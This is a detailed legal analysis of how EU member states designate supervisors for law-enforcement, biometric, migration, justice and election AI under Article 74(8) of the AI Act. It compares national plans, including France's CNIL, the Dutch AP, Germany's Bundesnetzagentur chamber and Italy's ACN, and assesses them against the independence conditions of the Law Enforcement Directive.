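# Data protection authorities as supervisors of biometric and law-enforcement AI under the EU AI Act

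## What Article 74(8) requires and why data protection authorities want the role

The EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. The Act bans a few practices, sets strict requirements for a longer list of "high-risk" uses, and leaves most enforcement to national bodies called market surveillance authorities. Member states can mostly choose these bodies themselves, but Article 74(8) limits their choice for AI used in policing, migration, justice and elections. For these uses, a state must name either its data protection authority, the independent body that enforces data protection law (in France, the CNIL), or another body that meets the same conditions of independence.

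Market surveillance is a product-safety concept. An authority checks goods already on sale or in use and can have dangerous ones corrected or withdrawn. *Article 14 Powers of market surveillance authorities* (2019), part of the EU's general regulation on market surveillance, requires states to give these authorities powers of investigation and enforcement, to be used in proportion to the harm. The AI Act extends that regulation to AI systems and adds powers suited to software. The European Commission's *Article 74* gives the authority full access to the data used to train, validate and test a high-risk system, and to the documentation of its provider (whoever develops the system and puts it on the market). The authority can get the source code only if it needs it to assess conformity and has either exhausted the tests and audits that the provider's documents allow or found them insufficient.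 According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to the authority, which can demand corrections and impose penalties.

### The systems covered

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses by area. Article 74(8) covers all of point 6 (law enforcement), point 7 (migration, asylum and border control) and point 8 (the administration of justice and democratic processes). It covers point 1 (biometrics) only when the systems are used for law enforcement, border management, or justice and democracy, so who supervises a biometric system depends on how it is used.

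Police might run a still from a CCTV camera against a database to find a burglary suspect. The European Commission's *Biometrics*, a page of worked examples, treats almost exactly this case as high-risk remote biometric identification, which means identifying people without their active involvement. Article 74(8) applies because the purpose is law enforcement. The same page also classes emotion recognition in call centres as high-risk, which would cover software that detects anger in the voices of callers to a shop's customer-service line. That software isn't used for law enforcement, so the member state may assign its supervision to a consumer or telecoms regulator. A single face-matching product can therefore have two supervisors, one for its police customers and another for its commercial ones.

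An AI system is not high-risk merely because police use it. The European Commission's *Law Enforcement* includes in point 6 a tool that scores how likely a detained young suspect is to reoffend. It excludes number-plate readers, gunshot detectors, and tools that predict where burglaries will happen without linking the prediction to identifiable people. Much police technology therefore falls outside the Article 74(8) supervisor's oversight of high-risk AI, though some of it still processes personal data.

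### Two routes and the test in Articles 41 to 44

The simpler option for a member state is to name its data protection authority, which the Act accepts as it stands. France's announced scheme does this, giving the CNIL a large share of the work. A state can instead name "any other authority designated pursuant to the same conditions" as those in Articles 41 to 44 of the Law Enforcement Directive, *Directive (EU) 2016/680* (2016), which governs personal data in policing and criminal justice. Germany's 2025 draft law chose this option, with a supervisory chamber inside the Federal Network Agency. Such a body must meet conditions written for data protection authorities, even if it has never enforced data protection law.

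Article 41 requires one or more independent public authorities, so a private certifier or an advisory committee would not qualify. A state may give the job of supervising police data to the authority that already enforces the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law.

Article 42 protects the authority's independence in its daily work. Members must stay free from outside influence, direct or indirect, and may "neither seek nor take instructions from anybody". They must avoid occupations that conflict with the post. The state must provide adequate staff, money and premises, let the authority choose its own personnel, and give it a separate public budget. A ministry department does not meet these requirements. Neither does a regulator that takes orders from a minister, unless the law rules out such orders for this particular task.

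Article 43 requires parliament, the government, the head of state or an independent appointing body to choose members through a transparent procedure, so appointment by the government is not in itself a defect. The directive's chapter on *Independent supervisory authorities* allows dismissal only for serious misconduct or when a member no longer meets the conditions for the post. Members must also have the qualifications and experience to do the job, particularly in data protection. This is awkward for a telecoms or product regulator, because a literal reading would require people with a data protection background to lead it. A looser reading would instead require whatever expertise the new job calls for, and Article 74(8) does not settle which reading is correct.

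Article 44 requires the state to set out in law the authority's establishment, the rules on its members' eligibility, appointment, reappointment and duties, and a term of at least four years. Some first appointments may be shorter so that terms do not all end together. A government that has only announced a body, or decided in cabinet to draft a bill, has not yet met this requirement, however independent the body may be in practice.

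Other market surveillance authorities face looser independence requirements. The European Commission says they should be "independent, impartial and unbiased", without the detailed guarantees on tenure and instructions. Its undated list of single points of contact (the one market surveillance authority in each state that deals with the public, the Commission and other states) includes Ireland's Minister for Enterprise, Tourism and Employment, who as a serving minister could hardly meet the requirements of Article 42.

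Whichever body a state names as supervisor, Article 74(8) says that market surveillance must not affect the independence of judicial authorities or interfere with them "when acting in their judicial capacity". A supervisor could presumably examine the documentation of a legal-research system that a company sells to courts, but it could not question how a judge weighed the system's output in a judgment.

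### The case for and against the data protection authorities

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, asked for the role on their behalf about two weeks before the Act entered into force. Its *Statement 3/2024* (2024), adopted on 16 July, recommended that states make these authorities market surveillance authorities for high-risk AI and also single points of contact. The second recommendation goes well beyond Article 74(8), which does not cover who represents a state. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (Pinto, 2025), a survey of national designations, lists the Board's grounds as independence, experience with related matters, and legal and technical skill. France's CNIL and Poland's UODO took the same position. All of these bodies had an interest in the outcome, so their arguments need to be weighed on their merits.

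The Commission's AI Office responded to the statement in a letter dated 29 August 2024, sent at the request of Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. In its reply to Lucilla Sioli of the AI Office, the EDPB welcomed a coordinated approach and stressed the "strong entanglement" between the AI Act and data protection law. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued EDPB response on the role of data protection authorities* dates that reply to 6 November 2024 and records that the EDPB was working on guidelines on how the GDPR and the AI Act interact and an opinion on AI models. Neither the statement nor the letters bound the member states, which could still choose which authority to designate.

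Their experience gives data protection authorities a good case for supervising Article 74(8) systems in particular. They already supervise how police forces handle personal data, and face matching depends on personal data at every step. *Should Data Protection Authorities Enforce the AI Act?* (Mazur, Novelli and Choińska, 2025) examines how well they have enforced existing law and looks for lessons in enforcement data from across the EU. Such data can show how often an authority acts, but it is weaker evidence of whether its staff could audit a training data set or test a system's accuracy, which is closer to the work the AI Act requires.

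That gap is the best argument for giving the role to a product regulator. The requirements for high-risk systems concern risk management, robustness, accuracy and technical documentation. Bodies that check machines or radio equipment have long experience of conformity work, though few have supervised a police force.

Independence is a clearer reason to choose the data protection authority. It already has the Article 42 guarantees, while a legislature that prefers another regulator has to create them, sometimes for a body that otherwise takes direction from a ministry. The Board also argues that having one supervisor for overlapping laws gives operators a single, consistent point of contact. This is plausible, because the data protection authority will be involved with any police face-matching system anyway, so choosing another regulator means two supervisors for the same software.

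The EU's own institutions are a test case for the combined model, because Article 74(9) makes the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) their market surveillance authority. Wiewiórowski (2026), in *Governance and Enforcement structure of the AI Act*, described the arrangement to members of the European Parliament on 4 March 2026, when he was Supervisor. The EDPS supervises the institutions under both data protection law and the AI Act. It also acts as a notified body, assessing certain biometric systems before the institutions use them. Wiewiórowski had set up an AI Act unit, under Sonia Perez Romero, that is organisationally independent of the data protection staff. The EDPS is also on its own list of fundamental rights authorities, the bodies that may obtain AI Act documentation for their own mandates, so one part of the office may have to request documents from another. He was considering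 new rules of procedure to govern this. Combining the roles therefore still requires coordination, but within a single authority.

He also described moving officers from other units and recruiting more with the Parliament's help in the budget procedure, and he left open whether the EDPS could run a proper regulatory sandbox (a supervised setting for testing new systems) with the staff it had. If a specialist EU body needed new staff for the work, smaller national authorities probably do too, and so would any other body competing for the role.

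Wiewiórowski recalled that many early commentators took the choice of the EDPS as a hint to the member states. The states chose differently for several reasons, and he called the scope of "the market" the most important. He did not elaborate, but he probably meant that the AI Act covers medical devices, machinery, credit scoring and many other areas where a data protection authority has no special standing. That explains why a state would want another regulator as its lead body, but it is a much weaker explanation for Article 74(8) systems, where the typical user is a police force or a border agency and the commercial market is small.

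Some governments also expected data protection authorities to be too strict. Pinto quotes a protest by Germany's data protection authorities, which said the government's draft justified passing them over partly by claiming that their focus on fundamental rights was a barrier to innovation. She contrasts them with France's CNIL, which is on good terms with business and got a large role. Two countries are weak evidence of a general pattern. A focus on fundamental rights also seems a poor reason to reject a supervisor for police AI, since Article 74(8) singles out these systems for supervision that meets a data protection standard of independence.

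### Deadlines, counts and the 2026 Omnibus

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to designate their authorities, and most missed the deadline. Pinto found that on 23 July 2025, 21 of the 27 had no implementing bill before parliament, 13 had not announced any authorities, and only Denmark and Lithuania had designated theirs in law. She attributes the delays to disputes over who should get which powers, slow legislatures and national politics. By 20 October, when she published, Italy had adopted a law, Germany and Hungary had released drafts, and France and Ireland had announced their choices, but most states had still not given their authorities legal powers.

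In July, Pinto could analyse plans from fourteen states. Nine included the data protection authority as a market surveillance authority (Bulgaria, Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Ireland, Latvia, Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain), and five left it out (the Czech Republic, Germany, Italy, Lithuania and Poland). The Bulgarian text came from a minor party and the German one predated an election, so the sample is less reliable than it looks. Pinto finds the exclusions at odds with the Act's recognition of data protection authorities, but that goes too far because Article 74(8) expressly allows another body. Whether the five states complied depends on whether their chosen bodies meet the conditions in Articles 41 to 44, which her count does not test.

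The European Commission's undated list of single points of contact names bodies for eight states, and three of those designations still await final adoption. The list is a poor measure of compliance because Denmark's entry is blank, even though Denmark had designated its authorities in law before the deadline. According to the same page, the Commission may open an infringement procedure against a state that failed to designate, and that procedure can end in the Court of Justice.

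The Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026, amends the Act to postpone the requirements for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (German text in the Amtsblatt der Europäischen Union's *Verordnung (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). High-risk systems intended for public authorities that are already on the market or in service by then have until 2 August 2030, or less if their design changes significantly. The Commission had proposed tying the start to the availability of technical standards, but the Council and Parliament insisted on fixed dates, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports. The recitals attribute the delay partly to states being late in setting up their authorities. The Omnibus did not postpone the duty to designate those authorities, so in December 2026 any state that has not done so is sixteen months late.

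The Omnibus does not change Article 74, so the two routes remain. It changes Article 75, which now makes the AI Office the sole supervisor of many systems built on general-purpose models (models that can perform a wide range of tasks) when the same company or group makes both the model and the system. AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, explains that national authorities still supervise AI used by police and border authorities and in the administration of justice. The exception for justice does not mention democratic processes, the other half of point 8. On that wording, the AI Office would supervise a tool for influencing voters that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. National authorities would supervise only the tool's outside users, such as a campaign that buys it.

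### What an authority can do when the state chooses another body

A data protection authority that is not given the market surveillance role keeps all its powers under data protection law. It can investigate a police force's face matching. As Wiewiórowski told the Parliament, it can also act on systems that the AI Act does not class as high-risk. It takes part in regulatory sandboxes that involve personal data, and the market surveillance authority notifies it of serious incidents.

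Article 77 adds a right to information for fundamental rights authorities, which the Omnibus changed in substance. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 77*, which compares the old and new wording, shows that such an authority could previously request documentation on Annex III systems directly and then inform the market surveillance authority. Now it must ask the market surveillance authority, which has to obtain the documents from the provider or deployer (the organisation using the system) where necessary and "without undue delay". The right now covers any information or documentation kept under the Act, and the two authorities must assist each other. If the documents do not show whether someone has broken fundamental rights law, the fundamental rights authority can make a reasoned request for technical testing, which the market surveillance authority must organise while closely involving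 the requesting authority.

The new procedure gives the chosen body control over access to information, and in some states that body will have been chosen over the data protection authority. The harm is limited because the recitals confirm that authorities may still demand information directly from operators under their other powers. For a police system that processes personal data, those powers will often be enough to open an investigation, and the data protection authority can order the police force to stop any unlawful processing. But it has no power under the AI Act to order the manufacturer to correct the system or to fine the manufacturer for breaching the high-risk rules.

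## France, the Netherlands, Spain, Ireland and Luxembourg: a role for the data protection authority

The governments of these five countries want their data protection authority to supervise AI under the Act, but only Ireland has put its allocation into force. The other four allocations were still proposals when last confirmed, in June or July 2026. The proposals broadly agree on migration and on biometrics used by the police. They differ on the courts, where any outside supervisor risks interfering with judges, and on how much other work the data protection authority should take on.

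### France

On 9 September 2025, five weeks after the deadline for designations, France's Directorate-General for Enterprises (DGE), part of the economy ministry, proposed to make 17 existing bodies market surveillance authorities. According to *EU AI Act Implementation*, an article on AI-Regulation.com from early 2026, the data protection authority (CNIL) would supervise 15 types of use, more than any other body. The consumer-protection directorate (DGCCRF) would have 14 and the audiovisual regulator (Arcom) 7, nearly all of them shared with another authority.

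The CNIL would supervise AI used in biometrics, policing and migration. Mondaq's *AI Regulation Distribution of Responsibilities Between French National Authorities* also lists the ban on real-time remote biometric identification for law enforcement and high-risk AI in employment among its responsibilities. The CNIL's remit would therefore be fairly broad, though narrower than that of an authority responsible for the whole Act.

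The DGCCRF would coordinate the 17 authorities day to day and act as single point of contact, while the DGE handled strategy. Both are ministry directorates, so neither is independent enough to supervise an Article 74(8) system. They would also have to coordinate without giving instructions. The DGCCRF could, for example, organise a joint inspection with the CNIL, but it could not tell the CNIL to drop a case against the police. ANSSI, the state cybersecurity agency, and PEReN, a government centre that analyses digital platforms, would provide a shared pool of technical experts. This partly answers the objection that data protection authorities lack engineers, but the CNIL would then depend on government experts to test systems that the government uses.

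No French law designates a supervisor for AI used in courts and elections. The DGCCRF cannot supervise either, for the reason just given. Arcom already monitors broadcasters during election campaigns and could plausibly share the supervision of AI used in elections with the CNIL. For the courts, a supervisor from within the judiciary seems more likely, since the Dutch and Luxembourg governments have both proposed one.

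The government put the designations in a November 2025 bill adapting French law to various EU rules, but removed them from the version it submitted to Parliament. The news service Contexte reported that France, under pressure from transposition deadlines, would finish regulating AI later. On 17 June 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks national implementation, still described the French model as a legislative proposal.

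The CNIL has one formal role under the Act, as a fundamental rights authority. Its *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026), published in May, dates this designation to 2025 and mentions further powers expected in 2026. Since the Omnibus, the CNIL has depended on a market surveillance authority to obtain documents in this role, and in June France still had no such authority for police AI. The CNIL therefore has to use its data protection powers to examine police software.

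### The Netherlands

The Dutch plan is much more detailed. Willemijn Aerdts, state secretary for economic affairs and climate, presented it to parliament on 20 April 2026 in the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken en Klimaat* (2026), alongside a six-week public consultation on the draft law. The plan names ten market surveillance authorities. The data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), would supervise AI in biometrics, law enforcement, migration, democratic processes, education, employment, public benefits and emergency services. It would also enforce nearly all of the Act's bans.

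The AP would supervise biometric systems whatever their purpose. A Dutch company selling face-matching software to both police forces and shops would therefore deal with one AI Act supervisor, although Article 74(8) would have allowed two.

Courts are the exception. The procurator general at the Supreme Court would supervise the AI systems of the ordinary courts, the Supreme Court, two specialised tribunals and the procurator general's own office. The president of the Council of State's Administrative Jurisdiction Division would supervise that division's systems. This would keep the government from supervising the courts, but each supervisor would partly be checking their own institution.

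These supervisors would have few means of enforcement. Article 2.5 of the draft law, the *Uitvoeringswet verordening artificiële intelligentie*, exempts them from the enforcement chapter, which contains the powers to fine and to order corrections. It also sets aside the article on corrective measures in the EU's market surveillance regulation. This seems to go further than Article 74(8) requires, since a rule against interfering with judges' judicial work need not prevent a supervisor from having a defective program repaired.

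The Dutch draft also appears to leave a gap. Point 8 of Annex III covers AI that helps to apply the law in alternative dispute resolution as well as in court, but the draft names supervisors only for the listed courts' systems. A company selling such a tool to private mediators would therefore seem to have no supervisor.

#### Independence inside the AP

The draft would separate AI supervision from data protection within the AP. One board member other than the chair would be responsible for the AI Act, and no decision under it would be valid without that member's vote. The staff would be divided in the same way, apart from support services. Aerdts described the two sides as independent of each other and equal in rank. The AI board member could block an AI decision but not take one alone, so a dispute between the two sides might leave a case undecided.

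The draft also limits the government's influence over the AP for some systems. For most AI, the minister could issue policy rules on how the AP applies the chapters on innovation and cooperation, and could specify what information it must provide. Article 6.2(4) excludes Article 74(8) systems from both powers. The AP would thus have more independence when supervising a police system than when supervising a recruitment tool, a distinction Article 74(8) also makes.

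#### Coordination, money and timing

The Dutch data protection authority (AP) would share coordination with the Rijksinspectie Digitale Infrastructuur (RDI), the digital infrastructure inspectorate. They would promote a common interpretation of the Act, build up expertise for the other authorities and publish a protocol on how they divide the work. The RDI would also be the single point of contact. The draft law assigns both of the RDI's roles to the minister of economic affairs and climate, because the inspectorate acts in the minister's name. This is acceptable for coordination, but it would disqualify the RDI from supervising police AI.

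The division follows *3e advies toezichtsstructuur AI-verordening* (2024), joint advice that AP and RDI sent to ministers on 7 November 2024. Aerdts wrote in the April letter that the cabinet had largely adopted the advice.

Members of parliament had doubts about the plan. In the Tweede Kamer's *Inbreng verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2026), which collects questions from five parties, the liberal VVD wanted a proper justification for spreading supervision so widely. The Christian democratic CDA asked how the AP would cope with the extra work and how its separate AI side would work in practice. JA21 asked which authority would lead when remits overlap, and what powers supervisors would have until the law takes effect.

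Funding is the most serious of these problems. Aerdts left open whether the authorities would get new funds or have to reallocate existing ones, and members of the PRO party said it was unrealistic to expect that costs would not rise substantially. *Bezuiniging op AP verzwakt privacytoezicht* (Monterie, 2026) reports that the government's September budget gave the AP €56.8 million for 2027, the year the high-risk rules start to apply. That is €3.1 million, or about 5 percent, less than in 2026. The government could still add money for the AI Act separately, and under its own plan it must fund the bill fully before submitting it to parliament.

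A staff shortage would also have legal consequences. If a company applies to test a high-risk system in real conditions and the authority does not answer in time, the draft treats the test as approved. An overstretched AP could therefore let a trial of police software go ahead without examining it.

The Dutch law was still a draft on 17 June 2026. After the consultation and feasibility checks, it must go to the Council of State for advice and then through both houses of parliament. Aerdts acknowledged that it would probably be late. She noted that the Act's obligations apply directly in the meantime, but the chosen authorities get formal powers to enforce them only when the Dutch law takes effect.

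### Spain

Spain has had a dedicated AI regulator since 2023, before the Act was adopted. The Spanish Artificial Intelligence Supervisory Agency (AESIA) is an autonomous agency within the digital transformation ministry. The Future of Life Institute lists it as the single point of contact and as one of several market surveillance authorities. Poland's planned commission would also be a specialist body, but it would be created under the Act.

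Because AESIA is attached to a ministry, it is a doubtful choice to supervise the systems covered by Article 74(8). The draft law that the Spanish cabinet approved in March 2025 divides these systems among other bodies. The data protection authority, the Agencia Española de Protección de Datos (AEPD), would supervise biometric systems, and migration and border systems linked to the security forces. The General Council of the Judiciary, which governs the judges, would supervise systems used in the administration of justice, and the Central Electoral Board would supervise those used in elections. AESIA would supervise most of the remaining high-risk uses.

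Spain's electoral board may not meet the Article 74(8) test, even though it consists of senior judges and professors and is independent of the government. Its members serve for the length of a parliament, so an early election could leave them short of the four-year term that Article 44 of the Law Enforcement Directive requires. Spanish lawmakers could solve this by giving members a fixed term or by making the AEPD responsible for election-related AI.

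The AEPD, whose president since 2025 has been Lorenzo Cotino, said in 2025 that it could use its existing powers against banned AI systems that process personal data, without waiting for the Spanish law. Most biometric systems process such data, since a face or a fingerprint is personal data. The Spanish law was still a draft on 17 June 2026.

### Ireland

Ireland acted by ministerial regulation, which is faster than passing a bill. Statutory Instrument 366 of 2025 designates 15 existing bodies as market surveillance authorities. The Future of Life Institute counts Ireland among the nine states that had designated both their market surveillance and notifying authorities by 17 June 2026.

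The Data Protection Commission (DPC), which Des Hogan has chaired since 2024, is one of the 15 bodies on Ireland's list. It already supervises how the Irish police handle personal data, so it satisfies Article 74(8) for policing, migration and biometrics without further legislation. How Ireland divides responsibility for courts and elections between the DPC and other bodies is less clear, and being on the list does not by itself give the DPC either area.

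The Minister for Enterprise, Tourism and Employment is the single point of contact for now. The government planned to hand that role by 2 August 2026 to a National AI Office, which would also coordinate the 15 authorities. The office was still only a plan in mid-June, and whether it opened on time is unconfirmed. A delay would leave the minister as the contact for the Commission and the public but would not affect the DPC's powers.

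### Luxembourg

Luxembourg would give its data protection authority, the Commission nationale pour la protection des données (CNPD), the widest role of the five. Elisabeth Margue, the minister for media and connectivity, submitted the Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi 8476* (2026) on 23 December 2024. The bill would make the CNPD the market surveillance authority for the Act except where it assigns the role to another regulator, for example in finance, insurance and critical infrastructure. The CNPD would supervise AI in policing, migration and elections, and most biometric systems. It would also be the single point of contact and had to set up a regulatory sandbox by August 2026. Chambre de Commerce's *The AI Act in Action*, an account of a conference in January 2026, names Tine A. Larsen as the CNPD's president.

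The government's explanatory text relies on the overlap with data protection law, and cites the EDPB's recommendation and the choice of the EDPS to supervise the EU institutions. These reasons are weaker for a system such as one that marks exams, where the hard questions may be about accuracy more than privacy.

In Luxembourg, a 2018 law on criminal-justice data created a separate judicial supervisory authority, the Autorité de contrôle judiciaire. The bill would extend its remit to AI that courts and prosecutors use in their judicial functions. It divides supervision according to who uses the system, whereas the Dutch draft divides it by type of use. For example, a tool that helps prosecutors judge the reliability of evidence counts as law enforcement under Annex III, so the AP would supervise it in the Netherlands, but in Luxembourg it could fall to the judicial authority.

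The bill also makes the CNPD the notified body for high-risk systems intended for police, immigration and asylum authorities. When a biometric system of this kind needs an outside conformity assessment, the CNPD would carry it out before the police start using the system, and would supervise it afterwards. The AI Act prescribes this arrangement, so it would apply to the Article 74(8) supervisor in every member state. It keeps private certifiers away from sensitive police systems, but an authority that later finds a serious fault may have to admit that its own assessment missed it.

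The Conseil d’État (2026), which reviews Luxembourg's bills, gave its opinion on 10 July 2026. It had no comments on the CNPD's roles as notified body and single point of contact, and did not object to the CNPD's designation as default supervisor. It formally objected to other parts of the bill. The bill names two general notifying authorities without dividing the work between them, and gives rule-making powers to authorities that cannot hold them under the constitution. The bill also has no procedure for cases where several authorities receive complaints about the same system, so they could investigate separately and impose conflicting penalties.

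Luxembourg's parliament must vote on a bill twice, at least three months apart, unless the Conseil d'État agrees to waive the second vote. The Conseil formally objected to the AI bill because it gives tasks to a medicines agency that a separate law has yet to create, and it refused the waiver until that law takes effect. This could delay the supervision of police AI. The bill was still pending when the Conseil issued its opinion, and no later vote is confirmed.

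### One police system in France and Luxembourg

Suppose both proposals become law and a police force in each country buys software to match CCTV stills against a database of photographs. From December 2027, certain organisations must carry out a test before using high-risk AI, and in August 2026 the Dutch AP was already urging them to prepare (Monterie 2026, *AP waarschuwt*). For a police force, the test is an assessment of the system's effects on fundamental rights, which the force must report to its market surveillance authority.

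In Luxembourg the authority is the CNPD, which may already know the software from the conformity assessment. If the software wrongly identifies a man as a burglary suspect, he can complain to the CNPD under both the AI Act and data protection law. The CNPD can examine the training data, check whether his photograph should have been in the database, inform the Commission directly, and order the company to correct the software. If prosecutors have used the match in their judicial work, the judicial authority may claim part of the case, and the bill does not yet specify which authority would lead.

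In France the man would complain to the CNIL, which could investigate the police and the company in much the same way. It could also ask ANSSI or PEReN to test the software, whereas the Luxembourg bill provides for no such help. The DGCCRF would handle contact with the Commission. If the company used the same matching engine in a product supervised by another French authority, the CNIL might not learn of a shared defect until that authority reported it. The CNPD would be more likely to supervise both products itself, but it would have to handle the burglary case alongside complaints about schools, employers and public benefits, with the resources of a much smaller country.

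## Germany, Italy and Poland: another regulator or a new commission

Germany, Italy and Poland have passed laws that put a body other than the data protection authority in charge of supervising police AI. Article 74(8) allows this only if the body meets the independence conditions of the Law Enforcement Directive. Germany created a special chamber inside its network regulator, Italy chose its cybersecurity agency, and Poland set up a new commission. Each choice has legal weaknesses, and Italy's are the most serious.

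### Germany

Germany's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026), known as the KI-MIG, has been in force since 29 July 2026. It makes the Bundesnetzagentur, or Federal Network Agency, which regulates energy, telecoms, post and railways, the default market surveillance authority and the single point of contact. Section 2(5) assigns Article 74(8) systems to an independent chamber within the agency. The agency's president chairs the chamber and sits with the two vice-presidents, and the three decide by majority. Klaus Müller, president since March 2022, previously led Germany's federation of consumer organisations.

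Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the bill sent to parliament on 9 March 2026, explains why the German government passed over the data protection authorities. The government expected that several authorities would dispute the boundaries of their remits and have to compete for scarce AI specialists. It also feared inconsistent interpretations, because data protection authorities concentrate on fundamental rights and have no experience of product regulation.

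The shortage of specialists is a good reason to concentrate the work. Consistency is a much weaker reason, because the same law leaves supervision of AI used by state police to as many as sixteen state authorities.

#### Testing the chamber against the directive

If the Federal Police bought software that matches CCTV stills against a database of photographs, the chamber would supervise it, but only if the chamber met the conditions in Articles 41 to 44 of the directive.

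Article 41 requires an independent public authority, and the chamber is only part of one. The government argued that "authority" has a broad meaning, and that placing an independent unit inside an existing body does no harm if nobody can supervise or instruct the unit. This seems reasonable, since the directive deals more with how the supervisor works than with where it sits in an organisation.

Article 42 is harder to satisfy. Section 4(3) of the German law closely follows its wording in requiring the chamber to act with complete independence and neither seek nor take instructions. But the chamber lacks its own staff and a separate budget, both of which the article requires. It uses the agency's employees, who answer only to the chamber's members while working for it. The government planned to cover the agency's extra costs from the digital ministry's budget.

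The members' other jobs are also a problem. The digital ministry has technical oversight of part of the agency's work, so the president may have to follow the ministry on one AI case and refuse any guidance from it on the next. In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Austria's data protection commission lacked complete independence, partly because the official who managed its daily business remained under a government superior and because its office was part of the Federal Chancellery. That ruling concerned an older directive and a different structure, but it shows that a ban on instructions may not be enough.

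The chamber comes closer to meeting the requirements on appointments. Germany's federal president appoints the agency's president and vice-presidents, and Article 43 permits appointment by a head of state. The government also pointed to existing legislation on their terms, reappointment and outside activities, which Article 44 requires a state to regulate. It did not mention dismissal, which Article 43 allows only in narrow circumstances. The KI-MIG also does not require any member to have data protection experience, so the chamber could fail a literal reading of Article 43 even if its technical staff were excellent.

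On balance, the chamber's decisions are well protected from direct orders, but its reliance on the agency's staff, money and leadership leaves serious legal doubt about its independence.

#### The Bundesrat's warning

On 27 March 2026, the Bundesrat (2026), which represents the state governments, asked the federal government to examine whether it could involve the data protection authorities in the chamber and comply with Articles 41 to 44, to avoid an infringement procedure. It warned that a chamber made up of the agency's own leaders might not meet the conditions.

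The Bundesrat also suggested that Article 74(8) might require either the data protection authority or a body designated under the directive itself. This second argument is less convincing, because the Act refers to an authority designated under the same conditions, which seems to allow a new body that has never supervised police data.

In a reply published on 1 April, the German government said that it had already examined the question thoroughly and that the chamber complied with all four articles, but it did not discuss them individually (Bundesregierung, 2026). The enacted law keeps the chamber but gives the data protection authorities no seat on it.

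Those authorities had campaigned for the role. Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider became federal data protection commissioner in September 2024, and her successor is Moritz Hennemann. The federal commissioner still supervises how the Federal Police process personal data. Under the government's plan, the commissioner's office would also write guidance with the AI supervisors and discuss difficult cases with them. This would give the office some influence over how the chamber interprets the Act, but no vote on whether to order a company to correct its software.

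#### State police

Most German police officers work for the states, so the chamber will not supervise most German police AI. Under Section 2(6), authorities chosen under state law supervise AI that state bodies develop or use. The government's reason was that the constitution does not allow a federal authority to supervise state bodies. The state supervisors must also meet the conditions of Article 74(8).

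A state's simplest option would be its own data protection commissioner, who already supervises the state police and has the necessary independence. As of December 2026, it is unconfirmed whether any state has formally made that choice.

The states mostly wanted a larger federal role. In the same opinion that questioned the chamber's legality, the Bundesrat proposed letting states transfer their supervisory duties, including those assigned to the chamber, to the Bundesnetzagentur by treaty. It also asked for at least a year to set up state authorities. The government agreed to consider the treaty option, but section 2(6) as enacted does not include it.

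The Bundestag, the directly elected house, passed the law on 11 June. The Bundesrat's digital committee then recommended mediation to rewrite it. According to the Bundesrat's *Empfehlungen der Ausschüsse* (2026), the committee feared duplicated work, conflicting interpretations and competition for the same few specialists. It objected to the division of supervision among the states, not to the chamber's independence. On 10 July the full Bundesrat (2026) decided not to call for mediation, which cleared the way for the law.

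If the Federal Police and a state force use the same face-matching software, the chamber will supervise the first and a state authority the second. If the state force wrongly identifies a man, he can complain to the Bundesnetzagentur's central complaints office, which must forward his complaint to the state authority and tell him which authority that is. The law is less clear about who would then order the company to correct the software for both forces. A coordination centre at the Bundesnetzagentur can help the two supervisors agree, but it cannot instruct either of them.

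#### Individual police operations

Under Section 4(5), the chamber also cannot review whether the police met the requirements for authorising and using certain biometric systems in a particular operation. This restriction covers live face recognition in public places, when the AI Act allows it, and later searches of recorded footage for a suspect.

The government wanted to avoid contradictory decisions in cases that courts can already review. According to its notes to the bill, for example, the chamber may check that the police documented a search through recorded footage, but not whether the search was lawful. The chamber could still examine the accuracy of the software and the data used to train it.

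This goes further than Article 74(8), which protects judges only when they act in their judicial capacity. The AI Act allows an administrative authority to authorise some searches of recorded footage, and section 4(5) keeps the chamber from reviewing those authorisations too. The gap matters most to people who never learn that the police searched for them and so never go to court. The data protection commissioner can still investigate such a search as a use of personal data, but the chamber might approve a system as a product without being able to judge a pattern of unlawful use.

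#### Staff and money

The German government estimated that the Bundesnetzagentur would need 33.2 specialist posts for all its tasks under the Act, and another 9.8 for administration. The working hours behind the estimate come to about 18 full-time posts for market surveillance, which would have to cover recruitment software, exam systems and much else as well as police AI. The federal data protection commissioner would need 4.6 posts for cooperation. The government left funding for the posts to later budget negotiations.

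The agency's coordination centre can also call on a new unit for assessing algorithms at ZITiS, the federal office that develops technology for the security services. The government planned eight posts for the unit. Its specialists may understand police software better than anyone at a network regulator, but their office mainly serves the police and intelligence services. The chamber would need its own expertise to check their findings independently.

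The estimate for the states was even less certain. The government put their one-off costs at €28,000 in total, but the Bundesrat rejected this figure as unrealistic and argued that nobody could produce a reliable estimate in the time allowed, particularly for the new task of supervising AI in state bodies. The chamber must report to parliament on its work every year. The first report, covering 2026, is due by 31 March 2027 and should give an early indication of whether the chamber has enough staff.

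### Italy

Italy legislated before Germany and Poland. Law 132/2025 took effect on 10 October 2025 and names the National Cybersecurity Agency (ACN) as market surveillance authority and single point of contact. The Agency for Digital Italy (AgID) is the notifying authority, which approves the organisations that certify AI systems. Financial regulators supervise AI in their own sector, but the law creates no separate supervisor for Article 74(8) systems, so ACN supervises them.

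ACN has useful technical expertise but fits the directive's conditions poorly. The prime minister directs national cybersecurity policy and can appoint and dismiss the agency's director general after discussion in cabinet. The director's initial term is four years at most, whereas Article 44 requires at least four. Germany tried to create an independent unit within a government-supervised agency, while Italy gave the work to the agency itself, without comparable protection against instructions.

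An Italian police force under one part of the government could therefore buy face-matching software and have it checked by ACN, an agency that answers to the prime minister. ACN might do this well, but Article 74(8) is meant to ensure that the public doesn't have to rely on the government to restrain itself.

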